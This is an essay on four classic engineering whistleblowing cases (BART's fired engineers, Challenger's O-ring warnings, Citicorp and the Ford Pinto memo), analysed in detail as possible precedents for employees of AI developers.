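# Classic engineering whistleblower cases as precedents for AI employees

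## What counts as whistleblowing, and which four cases are these?

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation goes outside the normal chain of command to disclose wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work there. The practice is much older than the term, which Cooke (2015), in *Whistle Blowing*, tentatively dates to the 1970s. Cooke adds that people have exposed wrongdoing from within wherever they have formed lasting associations.

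Four American cases dominate the way universities teach whistleblowing to engineers. In 1972 the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail agency fired three engineers who had warned about its train controls. In 1978 a structural engineer arranged for the Citicorp skyscraper in New York to be quietly strengthened. In 1986 rocket engineers argued unsuccessfully against launching the space shuttle Challenger. The fourth case concerns a 1973 Ford cost-benefit memo that the public learned about from a magazine article on the Ford Pinto. Employees of AI companies now face a version of the choice that some of these engineers faced, so the old cases are an obvious place to look for guidance. How much guidance they offer depends first on what the people in them did, which varied from case to case.

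### Drawing the boundary

Scholars disagree about what counts as whistleblowing. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* reproduces a broad definition from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1985), in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to anyone who "may be able to effect action". Under this definition, an employee who tells a supervisor about a falsified test is a whistleblower. The same work also gives a narrower definition, limited to non-public information that someone releases voluntarily, as a moral protest, outside normal channels. *Whistleblowing*, a teaching page from Oxford University Press, requires the recipient to be someone the employee is "not authorized to contact", whether inside or outside the organisation. The employee must also justifiably believe that the wrongdoing is serious and intend to stop it.

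A workable middle course is to define whistleblowing as going outside the chain of command, around the managers who would ordinarily hear the complaint, even if the complaint stays inside the organization. This definition doesn't require an intention to stop a wrong, since people often speak up after the harm has happened. It covers danger as well as wrongdoing, since a design can be unsafe even if no one misbehaved.

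Several related acts don't count as whistleblowing. An employee who objects through the chain of command is dissenting internally. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses "internal reporting" for any complaint made to someone within the organisation, and notes that the great majority of employees who raise a concern do so only internally. An external disclosure goes to a regulator, legislator, journalist, outside expert or the public. The gap between internal dissent and external disclosure matters because an employee can bypass every manager and still be talking to someone inside the organisation.

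An engineer who refuses to do the work, for example by not signing a certificate, withholds their own part in the decision, but outsiders learn nothing from the refusal and someone else may sign. Resigning in protest has the same limit unless the person who leaves also explains why to people who can act. Resignation and disclosure often go together. In *Whistleblowing*, an essay on the lessons of Challenger, Weil notes that people who advise whistleblowers recommend resigning before the disclosure or along with it, because retaliation (dismissal, demotion, isolation or other harm inflicted on someone for speaking) is so predictable. It follows so regularly that she half-seriously considers making it part of the definition of whistleblowing.

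Leaking is harder to separate from whistleblowing. To leak is to release information without permission, usually to the press and usually anonymously. The information need not expose any wrongdoing; it could be a product plan. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, defines government whistleblowing as the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified information. Her definition centres on the breach of secrecy, and she considers what the information reveals only when asking whether the breach was justified. So some leaks are whistleblowing and many are not, depending on whether the material shows wrongdoing.

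Finally, a professional may report their own error. This takes a different kind of courage, since the person risks their reputation and a lawsuit but accuses nobody else. In Weil's view, accusation makes whistleblowing morally complicated because the disclosure harms the people it accuses, who tend to retaliate.

### Two rules in the background

Engineering codes of ethics contain a paramountcy clause, which requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* quotes the wording that the National Society of Professional Engineers used at the time of the rail case, which required an engineer to regard the duty to the public welfare "as paramount" and to notify "the proper authority" of conditions that endangered public safety. How far that duty reaches inside an organisation is less clear than the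 wording suggests.

Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and need not state one. An engineer can therefore be fired even for following the profession's code, unless a statute, a contract or an exception recognised by the courts prevents it. When the three rail engineers sued, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asked the court for such an exception. According to Unger, its brief proposed that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

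### What the people in the four cases did

Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worked for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a public agency then building an automated railway. They came to doubt the train-control system Westinghouse was supplying and the way BART supervised the work. When their managers dismissed their memos and spoken complaints, they took written material to Daniel Helix, a member of the board, in late 1971. Management identified them and fired them in March 1972. They sued, and in 1975 they settled for a reported $75,000.

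The engineers' approach to Helix counts as whistleblowing under some definitions. Ethical Systems would call it internal reporting, because Helix was part of the organisation. But the engineers had bypassed all their managers, which meets the chain-of-command test, and Oxford University Press' definition expressly allows for an internal recipient. The engineers were still cautious. Unger finds it difficult to see anything irresponsible in engineers addressing their own board, and he reports that Bruder had politely turned away a newspaper reporter some months before the firings. Helix, not the engineers, gave the story to the press. Their clearest step outside the organisation came in February 1972, when Bruder telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers to ask for support the day before the board met in public.

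The Challenger case has two parts, one before the launch and one after. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch while the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's executives conferred and reversed the advice, and the shuttle broke apart the next day with seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

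Everything the engineers did that night was internal dissent or refusal. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, argued against the launch in the meeting meant for such arguments, and by his own later account he and his colleagues in Utah accepted management's decision once it was made. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project and represented the company at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation (Michigan Public, *Remembering Allan McDonald*, 2021), and a Thiokol vice president signed it instead. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in the room, and Weil thinks he seems to have stepped outside approved channels by doing so. That looks doubtful, because he was the company's liaison to those managers, who told him that the matter was not his concern but that they would pass his points on.

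Both men acted differently after the accident. Sitting at the back of a closed hearing of the presidential commission, McDonald heard a NASA official say that Thiokol had some concerns but had approved the launch. Nobody had asked McDonald to speak, according to the U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*, an account of a talk he gave years later. He raised his hand, then walked down towards the commissioners and told them that the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. This was whistleblowing on almost any definition, because he volunteered hidden information to people outside his company who had the power to act on it.

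Boisjoly's testimony is more of a borderline case. Weil points out that a presidential commission is a legally proper place to speak, so Boisjoly did not leave approved channels, though "the account he gave was not the approved account." The disaster he had warned of had also already happened, so it is awkward to say that he testified to stop it. His testimony still counts under the chain-of-command test, since Thiokol's managers had no say over what he told the commissioners. It also meets a requirement that the wrong be ongoing, because NASA was giving the commission a misleading story. By May 1986, after the two men told the commission that Thiokol had moved them into lesser jobs, the *Los Angeles Times* had used the label in a headline, "Punishing the Whistle-Blowers." Thiokol told the commission that it had demoted nobody.

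The Los Angeles Times article *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes a vice president of the engineers' employer as saying that the company had only "changed a lot of duties".

The Citicorp case is not whistleblowing, because nobody went around a superior. In the summer of 1978 William LeMessurier, the tower's structural consultant, concluded that winds striking the building at its corners could overload joints that contractors had bolted instead of welded. He told the architects' lawyer, the insurers, Citicorp's executives and city officials, and crews welded steel plates over the joints at night. Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* presents this as a lesson in professional behaviour, and it may be one, since he reported a flaw in his own building. The treatment of the public was closer to the opposite of whistleblowing. The press release mentioned only a refit for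 slightly higher winds, while officials prepared a plan to evacuate the surrounding blocks. A welder or junior engineer who took that plan to a newspaper would have been a whistleblower.

The Pinto memo is even further from whistleblowing. Ford staff prepared it for the federal safety regulator to support the company's objection to stricter fuel-system rules. It estimated the rules' costs at $137 million and their benefits at $49.5 million, valuing each burn death at $200,000. Ford was using the official channel to make its own argument, and it was a journalist who made the memo notorious, in *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977). The case belongs in the ethics courses because it raises the question of what Ford's engineers knew about the car's fuel tank and what they did about it, which can't be learned from the memo.

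### Using an old case as a precedent

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that a court follows because the facts that mattered then are present again. None of the four cases is a legal precedent for engineers who warn. The BART suit might have become one, but the engineers settled shortly after the IEEE filed its brief, and no court ruled on the argument. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* reports that lawyers have still used the argument in later suits. The four cases are precedents only in the looser sense used in moral argument, where someone judges the old case, identifies the features that support that judgement, and argues that a new case shares them.

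So the relevant features have to match. Hjortsvang had been writing memos to his superiors since April 1969, more than two years before he and the others approached Helix. If that history is part of why their conduct seems right, the case supports an employee who goes to the board after giving managers a chance to respond, but it gives little support to one who calls a reporter in the first week. It also matters that BART's board governed a publicly funded public body, unlike a private company's board.

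The facts also have to be right, and accounts of these cases often get them wrong. The Pinto memo's table, as printed in Mother Jones (1977), has a heading that refers to fuel leakage in a rollover test, and its sums cover 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. Yet people commonly retell the memo as Ford's decision to let Pinto drivers burn in rear-end collisions. The Online Ethics Center's page on Citicorp now notes recent wind studies that found head-on winds, not corner winds, put the governing load on the tower. Those studies raise the possibility that the repairs were unnecessary. LeMessurier may still have acted well on what he believed, but engineers now dispute that the repairs averted a catastrophe.

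The stories that survive are also a biased sample. Weil mentions the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, a defect well known inside the companies involved, which nobody exposed before a crash near Paris killed 346 people in 1974. Silence like this leaves no hero to teach about, and neither does a warning that turns out to be wrong. An employee deciding whether to speak cannot yet know whether their own warning is right.

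### Why AI employees come into it

The comparison with AI companies depends on what insiders can see. Weil writes that engineers have the technical knowledge and the position to detect dangers to the public, but usually cannot get a danger dealt with unless they persuade somebody else to act. Challenger shows that warnings may not reach even the people in charge. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the presidential commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched had he known. Only a few people had the written record. Boisjoly believed that turning in his memos changed the investigation because the commissioners could no longer confine themselves to technical causes.

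Employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can be in a similar position. They may see test results, security failures or the behaviour of an unreleased model, and their employer largely decides which of these regulators or the public will hear about. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in a 2024 open letter that claimed a "right to warn".

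## Why were three BART engineers fired in 1972?

BART's managers never put their reasons for the dismissals in writing. Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART* (1974) reports that Holger Hjortsvang, one of the engineers, said the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused all three of disloyalty. They had confidentially told a BART board member that neither the agency nor its consultants were properly supervising work on the electronics that would drive the trains.

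### What the train control had to do

On older American systems such as Chicago's, a motorman drove the train by hand. On BART, electronics were to drive the trains at up to 80 miles per hour. Each train, however long, would carry one operator, who would mostly watch the track and make announcements.

*Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978) describes three parts of train control. Automatic train protection keeps trains a safe distance apart and limits their speed. Automatic train operation drives each train as close to that limit as possible and stops it at stations. Automatic train supervision dispatches the trains and adjusts the schedule.

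To keep trains apart, BART's equipment detects where they are by sending electrical signals through each section of the rails. When a train enters a section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and weaken the signal, which shows that the section is occupied. The rails also carry a coded speed command, between 0 and 80 miles per hour, which antennas on the train pick up. Circuits on board compare the command with the train's speed and apply the brakes if the train is going too fast.

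Railway engineers expect safety circuits to be fail-safe, meaning that a broken circuit may stop the train but must not cause anything dangerous, such as the doors opening while the train is moving. Turner points out that this requirement makes reliable equipment much harder to design. A control system can meet the requirement and still be a bad one, because each safe failure may leave a train stopped on the line.

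### What each engineer found wrong

BART had hired a consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff-Tudor-Bechtel (PBTB), to design the railway and manage its construction. In 1967 Westinghouse won the train-control contract with a bid of about $26 million, roughly $3 million below the next-lowest bid. Roberts writes in *BART History*, which carries the name of BART's public information office, that the law required BART to choose the lowest bidder. BART therefore relied on its own engineers and PBTB to check what Westinghouse delivered.

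Hjortsvang, a systems engineer in the maintenance section since 1966, thought neither BART nor PBTB was equipped to oversee the development of the control and propulsion systems. BART had no systems engineering group to do it. He had spent ten months working with the Westinghouse group responsible for the train control, which left him with grave doubts. In one of five memos to his superiors, he predicted that once the full system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

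Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst, began working with Hjortsvang in 1971 and also wrote critical memos. Unger reports that his superiors gave him vague spoken answers and warned him not to become a "troublemaker".

Robert Bruder worked in a different department, construction, where he had monitored parts of the project since 1969. He thought BART and PBTB were both supervising installation and testing in an "unprofessional" way, and that BART was announcing opening dates it obviously could not meet. His managers were no more responsive than Hjortsvang's.

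### From memos to the boardroom

In November 1971, the three engineers approached Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors, with written material that included a memo by Hjortsvang on BART's system engineering. Helix did not owe his seat to BART's managers, because county supervisors and mayors appointed the directors. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang described the contact as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and at the time Hjortsvang thought the worst thing Helix could do with their proposals was to "go public."

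Helix consulted two other directors and gave the whole board and BART's top managers a report on the problems. Then he went to the press, as Hjortsvang had feared.

The board took up the dispute at a public meeting on 24 or 25 February 1972; Unger could not establish which. Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms of the train control. It is unclear whether Helix, the three engineers, or both had engaged him. Representatives of PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors then backed management by ten votes to two, which would account for all twelve seats on the board, although one of Unger's sources put the vote at eight to two.

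Management tried to find out who had given Helix his material. The three engineers falsely denied being behind his intervention, but managers identified them anyway. BART told them to resign or be fired, on 3 March according to Unger or 2 March according to Hjortsvang. They refused, and BART fired them immediately, without giving written reasons or allowing an appeal.

### Management's side

BART's reasoning is hard to reconstruct because its managers refused to explain it. They did not respond when the engineers asked for hearings, and they declined to meet the California Society of Professional Engineers, which Bruder had asked for help. Unger wrote to three of the managers and got one reply, from Blankenzee's supervisor, who would not comment because of pending legal action. Unger therefore built his account from documents, many of them from the engineers and their supporters. The later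 book *Divided loyalties* (Perrucci, Schendel and Trachtman, 1980) considers personal ambition and organisational politics as well as professional ethics. Unger says it mainly presents management's point of view.

An employer could reasonably have objected to several things. The engineers went behind their managers' backs to a director, who then made the dispute public. Because they stayed anonymous, the other directors could not question them or judge how much each man had seen for himself. They also lied when their managers asked whether they were involved. A transit agency must be able to trust what its engineers say, and a lie damages that trust even if the motive is good.

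The complaint that the engineers went behind their managers' backs is the weakest of these. Hjortsvang and Blankenzee had already put their criticisms in writing to their superiors, and Bruder had raised his with his own managers. Given the warnings about troublemaking, it is also understandable that they wanted to stay anonymous. Their lie is harder to defend. It had no bearing on the quality of the train control, but it gave BART a separate reason to distrust them and later weakened their lawsuit.

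### Did later events prove them right?

The California Society of Professional Engineers was the first outside body to investigate. Its president, William Jones, asked the local Diablo chapter to study the case. He said the society was convinced that the engineers "acted in the best interest of the public welfare" when they went to the board. On 19 June 1972 the society sent the state senate a report on BART by Roy Anderson, a chapter member. The state legislature used that report as the starting point for its own investigation, which led to the Post report of November 1972. The Post report described several instances of mismanagement but did not mention the three men.

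In November some of the society's officers, including Jones himself, charged the Diablo chapter with unethical conduct for investigating BART, citing a rule in the ethics code against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the society withdrew from the affair around the end of the year. In *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, Unger attributes the withdrawal to apparent pressure from members who worked for the PBTB firms.

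By then BART had had its first accident. It opened its first line on 11 September 1972, and on 2 October a two-car train entered Fremont station too fast, went through a sand barrier at the end of the platform and came to rest on a dirt slope. Nobody died and the injuries were minor. Investigators traced the accident to a faulty crystal oscillator on the train, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for Congress. The oscillator ran at the wrong frequency and so generated too high a speed command. Unger later attributed the accident to a short circuit in a transistor, but BART's own history and Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* (1973) both attribute it to the crystal.

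Unger overstates the case when he writes that the crash decisively confirmed the engineers' concerns. He does not credit any of them with warning about the oscillator or about trains speeding up when they should be slowing down. The one prediction he reports in detail, Hjortsvang's, was about failures that would bring trains to a halt, but the train at Fremont did not stop when it should have.

The accident does fit the engineers' broader complaint. The Office of Technology Assessment calls the fault a design defect, and a design that lets one bad crystal send a train into a station too fast is not fail-safe. Better supervision of the design or testing might have caught the fault before passengers were aboard. But well-run projects miss faults too, so one accident is weak evidence of how well BART and PBTB were supervising the work.

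The official reviews are better evidence. In January 1973, a panel of three senior engineers told the state senate that the engineering of the train control was substandard. One of them, Bernard Oliver, a former president of the IEEE, wrote to a Westinghouse vice president that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people". Investigators also found a problem that was potentially more serious than the crystal. A train's wheels did not always connect the rails well enough to weaken the signal, so the system could fail to detect the train.

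Federal accident investigators came closest to Hjortsvang's own complaint that nobody at BART was responsible for the system as a whole. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development*, a study of the Fremont accident and of how BART managed safety, recommended abandoning the fail-safe concept and taking an organised, disciplined approach to the safety of the system.

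State regulators also tightened their supervision. According to a state review of the California Public Utilities Commission (1977), the commission assigned an electrical engineer and a railway operations specialist to BART full-time in early 1973. It expanded this staff from two to six in 1975, after a fatal collision between a BART train and a maintenance vehicle, and after other trains collided in a yard. Nothing links those collisions to anything the three engineers had said. The detection problem outlasted the dispute. Turner writes that BART was still keeping trains a full station apart in 1978 because of reported losses of detection.

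These reviews were not entirely independent. The legislature's investigation began from a report by the engineers' supporters, and Oliver later sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study. BART's defenders, whose case the congressional study sets out, argued that the design had all the fail-safe provisions of a conventional railway but provided them in ways that traditional signal engineers did not appreciate. They also said that BART's safety record was comparable to that of other transit systems, but that its accidents attracted more attention. The argument about the safety record has some force, but it does not address the complaints about supervision or reliability.

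Hjortsvang was broadly right about reliability. He predicted one stopped train every three and a half hours, or four in a 14-hour day. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1976 that about a third of the trains BART sent out in the morning broke down before the end of the day. If BART was still running about 30 trains, as Roberts says it was in late 1974, that would be about ten breakdowns a day. This count includes every kind of fault, not only train control failures, so it cannot be used to check his exact figure.

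BART eventually took a similar view of its contractors. In November 1974 it sued PBTB, Westinghouse and other suppliers for more than $200 million, alleging faulty design and manufacture. At the time, it was also fighting a suit by the three engineers, whom it had fired after they criticised Westinghouse's work. The engineers had been right about the supervision and the unreliability. Although the accident made them look prophetic, there is no good evidence that they foresaw it.

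### The lawsuit and the settlement

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000 about a year after their dismissal, alleging breach of contract and deprivation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him by calling him a troublemaker. The court in Alameda County scheduled the trial for 25 October 1974, according to Friedlander, but the case was still unresolved in January 1975.

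The IEEE became involved through its Committee on Social Implications of Technology, whose newsletter published Unger's account of the dismissals in September 1973. The following March, the committee asked the institute's directors to intervene for the three engineers and to set up a permanent way of supporting others in the same position. The directors chose a cautious form of intervention, a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider to a lawsuit offers the court an argument. In the brief, filed on 9 January 1975, the IEEE argued only the general point about an implied promise to protect public safety and took no position on what had happened at BART.

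BART offered to settle shortly afterwards. Stokes had resigned in June 1974, and that December an elected board had replaced the appointed one that voted with management in 1972. It is not known whether these changes in leadership made BART more willing to settle.

The $75,000 settlement that Unger reports was apparently for all three engineers together, but IEICE, a Japanese engineering society, says BART paid $75,000 to each, or $225,000 in total. The engineers gave up more than nine-tenths of their claim if Unger is right, and about three-quarters if IEICE is. Unger's figure is probably more reliable because he followed the case from early on, though he presents it only as a reported figure.

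They accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning, and Unger says their false denials to management added to the uncertainty. They also had no equivalent of the federal law that now protects transit workers who report hazards.

The engineers needed one to two years to get their careers back on track, and Unger says there were indications that BART's management had made it harder for them to find work. In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for members who faced retaliation for following its ethics code. The same year, its Committee on Social Implications of Technology gave the three its first award for outstanding service in the public interest, a certificate and $750 each. They later felt they could not have justified doing anything else.

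## Why did the O-ring warnings not stop the Challenger launch?

BART's managers mostly dismissed their engineers' concerns. The engineers at Morton Thiokol got further, because their vice president of engineering presented their case to NASA before Thiokol's executives withdrew it. The officials supervising the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama never passed that case on to the people in charge of the launch.

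### How the joint sealed

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases packed with solid fuel. At each joint, the rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around the joint to close the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. When the motor lit, the pressure would push the putty towards the first ring, the primary, and the air trapped between them would force the ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring was meant to seal the gap in the same way.

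In 1977, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers filled a motor case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The gap at a joint opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch because the two metal parts bent away from each other, an effect called joint rotation. The engineers had calculated that pressure would close the gap. Joint rotation happens within a fraction of a second of ignition, so an O-ring has to spring outwards quickly to stay in contact with the metal.

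Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Boisjoly, the seal specialist, compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between two plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

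Those times are much longer than an ignition. Thiokol's engineers expected the secondary ring to seal if needed within the first 170 milliseconds, but gave it only a slight chance after 330. If cold delayed the primary ring from sealing, hot gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal.

The plate tests did not fully reproduce launch conditions, because no gas pushed the ring into place. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, pointed to two other tests in which a ring under gas pressure sealed at 30°F. But those tests used a laboratory fixture, not a real joint. The Commission later traced the accident to failed seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster.

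### The warnings before January 1986

NASA's engineers raised the earliest objections, and Thiokol resisted them, doubting that the joint opened as far as the engineers believed. In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his own superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

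In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was unreliable once the joint had rotated. It reclassified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so senior officials waived the rule the following March. Managers at both organisations kept talking about the secondary ring as though it would work.

Shuttle boosters were coming back with scorched O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. After more erosion in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA relied on that narrow margin to accept the erosion.

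The January 1985 flight was more alarming. Its O-rings were at 53°F at launch, colder than on any earlier flight. Afterwards Boisjoly found grease blackened with soot behind the primary ring in two field joints, the joints that crews assemble at the launch site. Hot gas had got past the ring before it sealed. Engineers call this blow-by, and it had never happened in a field joint before. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely but that the condition was acceptable. Marshall's 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page by the time it reached NASA's top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

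In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which required NASA to address the problem before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row.

That failure prompted Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985 to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team. Lund announced one on 20 August, the day after managers from Thiokol and Marshall assured NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly.

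The team got little help. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, the manager of the booster's ignition system, began a report to McDonald, the booster project's director, with the word "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work, and that staff in manufacturing, quality control and purchasing were resisting requests. Boisjoly sent management a similar complaint three days later. By December the team had run one hot-gas test and had learned mainly that it needed a different test chamber. Ebeling told the Commission that he had thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors but had not said so to the right people.

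McDonald himself asked NASA on 10 December to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although he noted that a full solution would take some time. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the case for closure, testified that he did so at Marshall's request. Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up in Challenger's readiness review.

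### The evening of 27 January

Forecasters expected temperatures at the launch site to fall to about 20°F overnight. Ebeling gathered his colleagues that afternoon, then phoned McDonald in Florida. McDonald told him to involve Lund and to make sure the engineers, not the programme managers, made the decision.

In a first call with Marshall, at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, took this as a recommendation to delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, told the Commission that he had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to inform Aldrich.

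The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the seal. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that colder was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that a flight launched at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had far more soot, and that it was blacker. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

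George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that nothing in the data overturned the existing case for flying, and that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. Ebeling, who was in Utah, remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy admitted he might have said something like that, but said he had met nobody outside the room in Florida who heard it.

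Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, said he could not recommend launching over his engineers' advice, and asked for five minutes off the line. Before Thiokol muted its line, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching, but McDonald spent the break telling Mulloy and Reinartz that the boosters were not qualified for such cold and that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

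Thiokol's five-minute caucus lasted thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who supervised the design of the rocket cases, walked up to the executives and sketched the joint, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive made the decision among themselves. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, and nobody polled the engineers.

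The executives reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would hold. Kilminster read this out when the call resumed at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Russell, who was in the Utah room, told The Public's Radio in a report marking the accident's fortieth anniversary that his greatest regret was not saying then that there was a dissenting view.

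Kilminster signed the written recommendation. McDonald's refusal to sign it is famous, but Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. Somebody else could still have asked McDonald without Mulloy's knowledge. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a booster issue that his own level of management had resolved.

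### What the flight record showed

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. The Commission's table of O-ring damage gives the following count for the field joints, the type of joint that failed.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

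On the evening of the teleconference, the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures show no clear pattern. The link between cold and damage appears only when the 16 undamaged flights are added, because all of them were warm. The Commission's count of 20 warm flights also includes the three damaged flights at 70°F or above and one whose boosters sank.

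If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with O-ring damage would be randomly distributed among the 23. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, and 35 of them include only damaged flights. The chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage would then be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%.

That figure overstates the evidence a little. The 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the results. On the flight launched at 63°F, inspectors found only a path through the putty and signs of heat on the ring, with no erosion or soot. If that flight counts as undamaged, the chance of finding at least three damaged flights among the coldest four rises to about 4%.

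A change in leak testing may also have caused some of the damage. In February 1984 crews began testing field joints at 200 pounds per square inch, up from 50 or 100, and the extra pressure could blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-ring. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did eleven warmer ones, only two of which had damage. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is 15 in 1,365, about 1.1%. So the leak test is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

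All of these flights returned safely, so O-ring damage did not always lead to disaster. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the risk of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the joint temperature when Challenger launched, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer. Waiting for a warmer day would have been an easy choice if the decision-makers had seen both estimates. But at a 13% risk the shuttle would probably have survived, and the engineers would have looked wrong even though their advice was good.

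### Why nobody showed this chart

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. He thought a single plot of O-ring damage against temperature, covering every flight, would have made the danger obvious.

Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two colleagues replied in 2002 that the engineers could not have drawn that plot because they did not have the temperatures for all the earlier flights. The four also argued that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and plotted the wrong effect. His measure of damage combined erosion with blow-by, and it was blow-by that frightened the engineers.

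The flight record supports them on this last point. Only two earlier flights had blow-by in a field joint, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so a plot of blow-by alone would have helped Mulloy. Boisjoly therefore kept returning to the amount and colour of the soot. He was arguing from how the seal worked, and he had been trying since October to get more data on how cold rubber responds.

Tufte was still right that the full record contained a useful warning. But NASA and Thiokol should have assembled that record during the year after the cold flight, not the afternoon before the launch. The Commission found that neither had ever done the analysis.

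### Pressure, and who had to prove what

A common explanation is that managers put the schedule ahead of safety, and there is evidence for it. NASA had already delayed this launch five times, according to The Public's Radio, and wanted to show that the shuttle could fly in any month. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. The Commission blamed more than Thiokol's wish to please its customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it found that managers at both organisations knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

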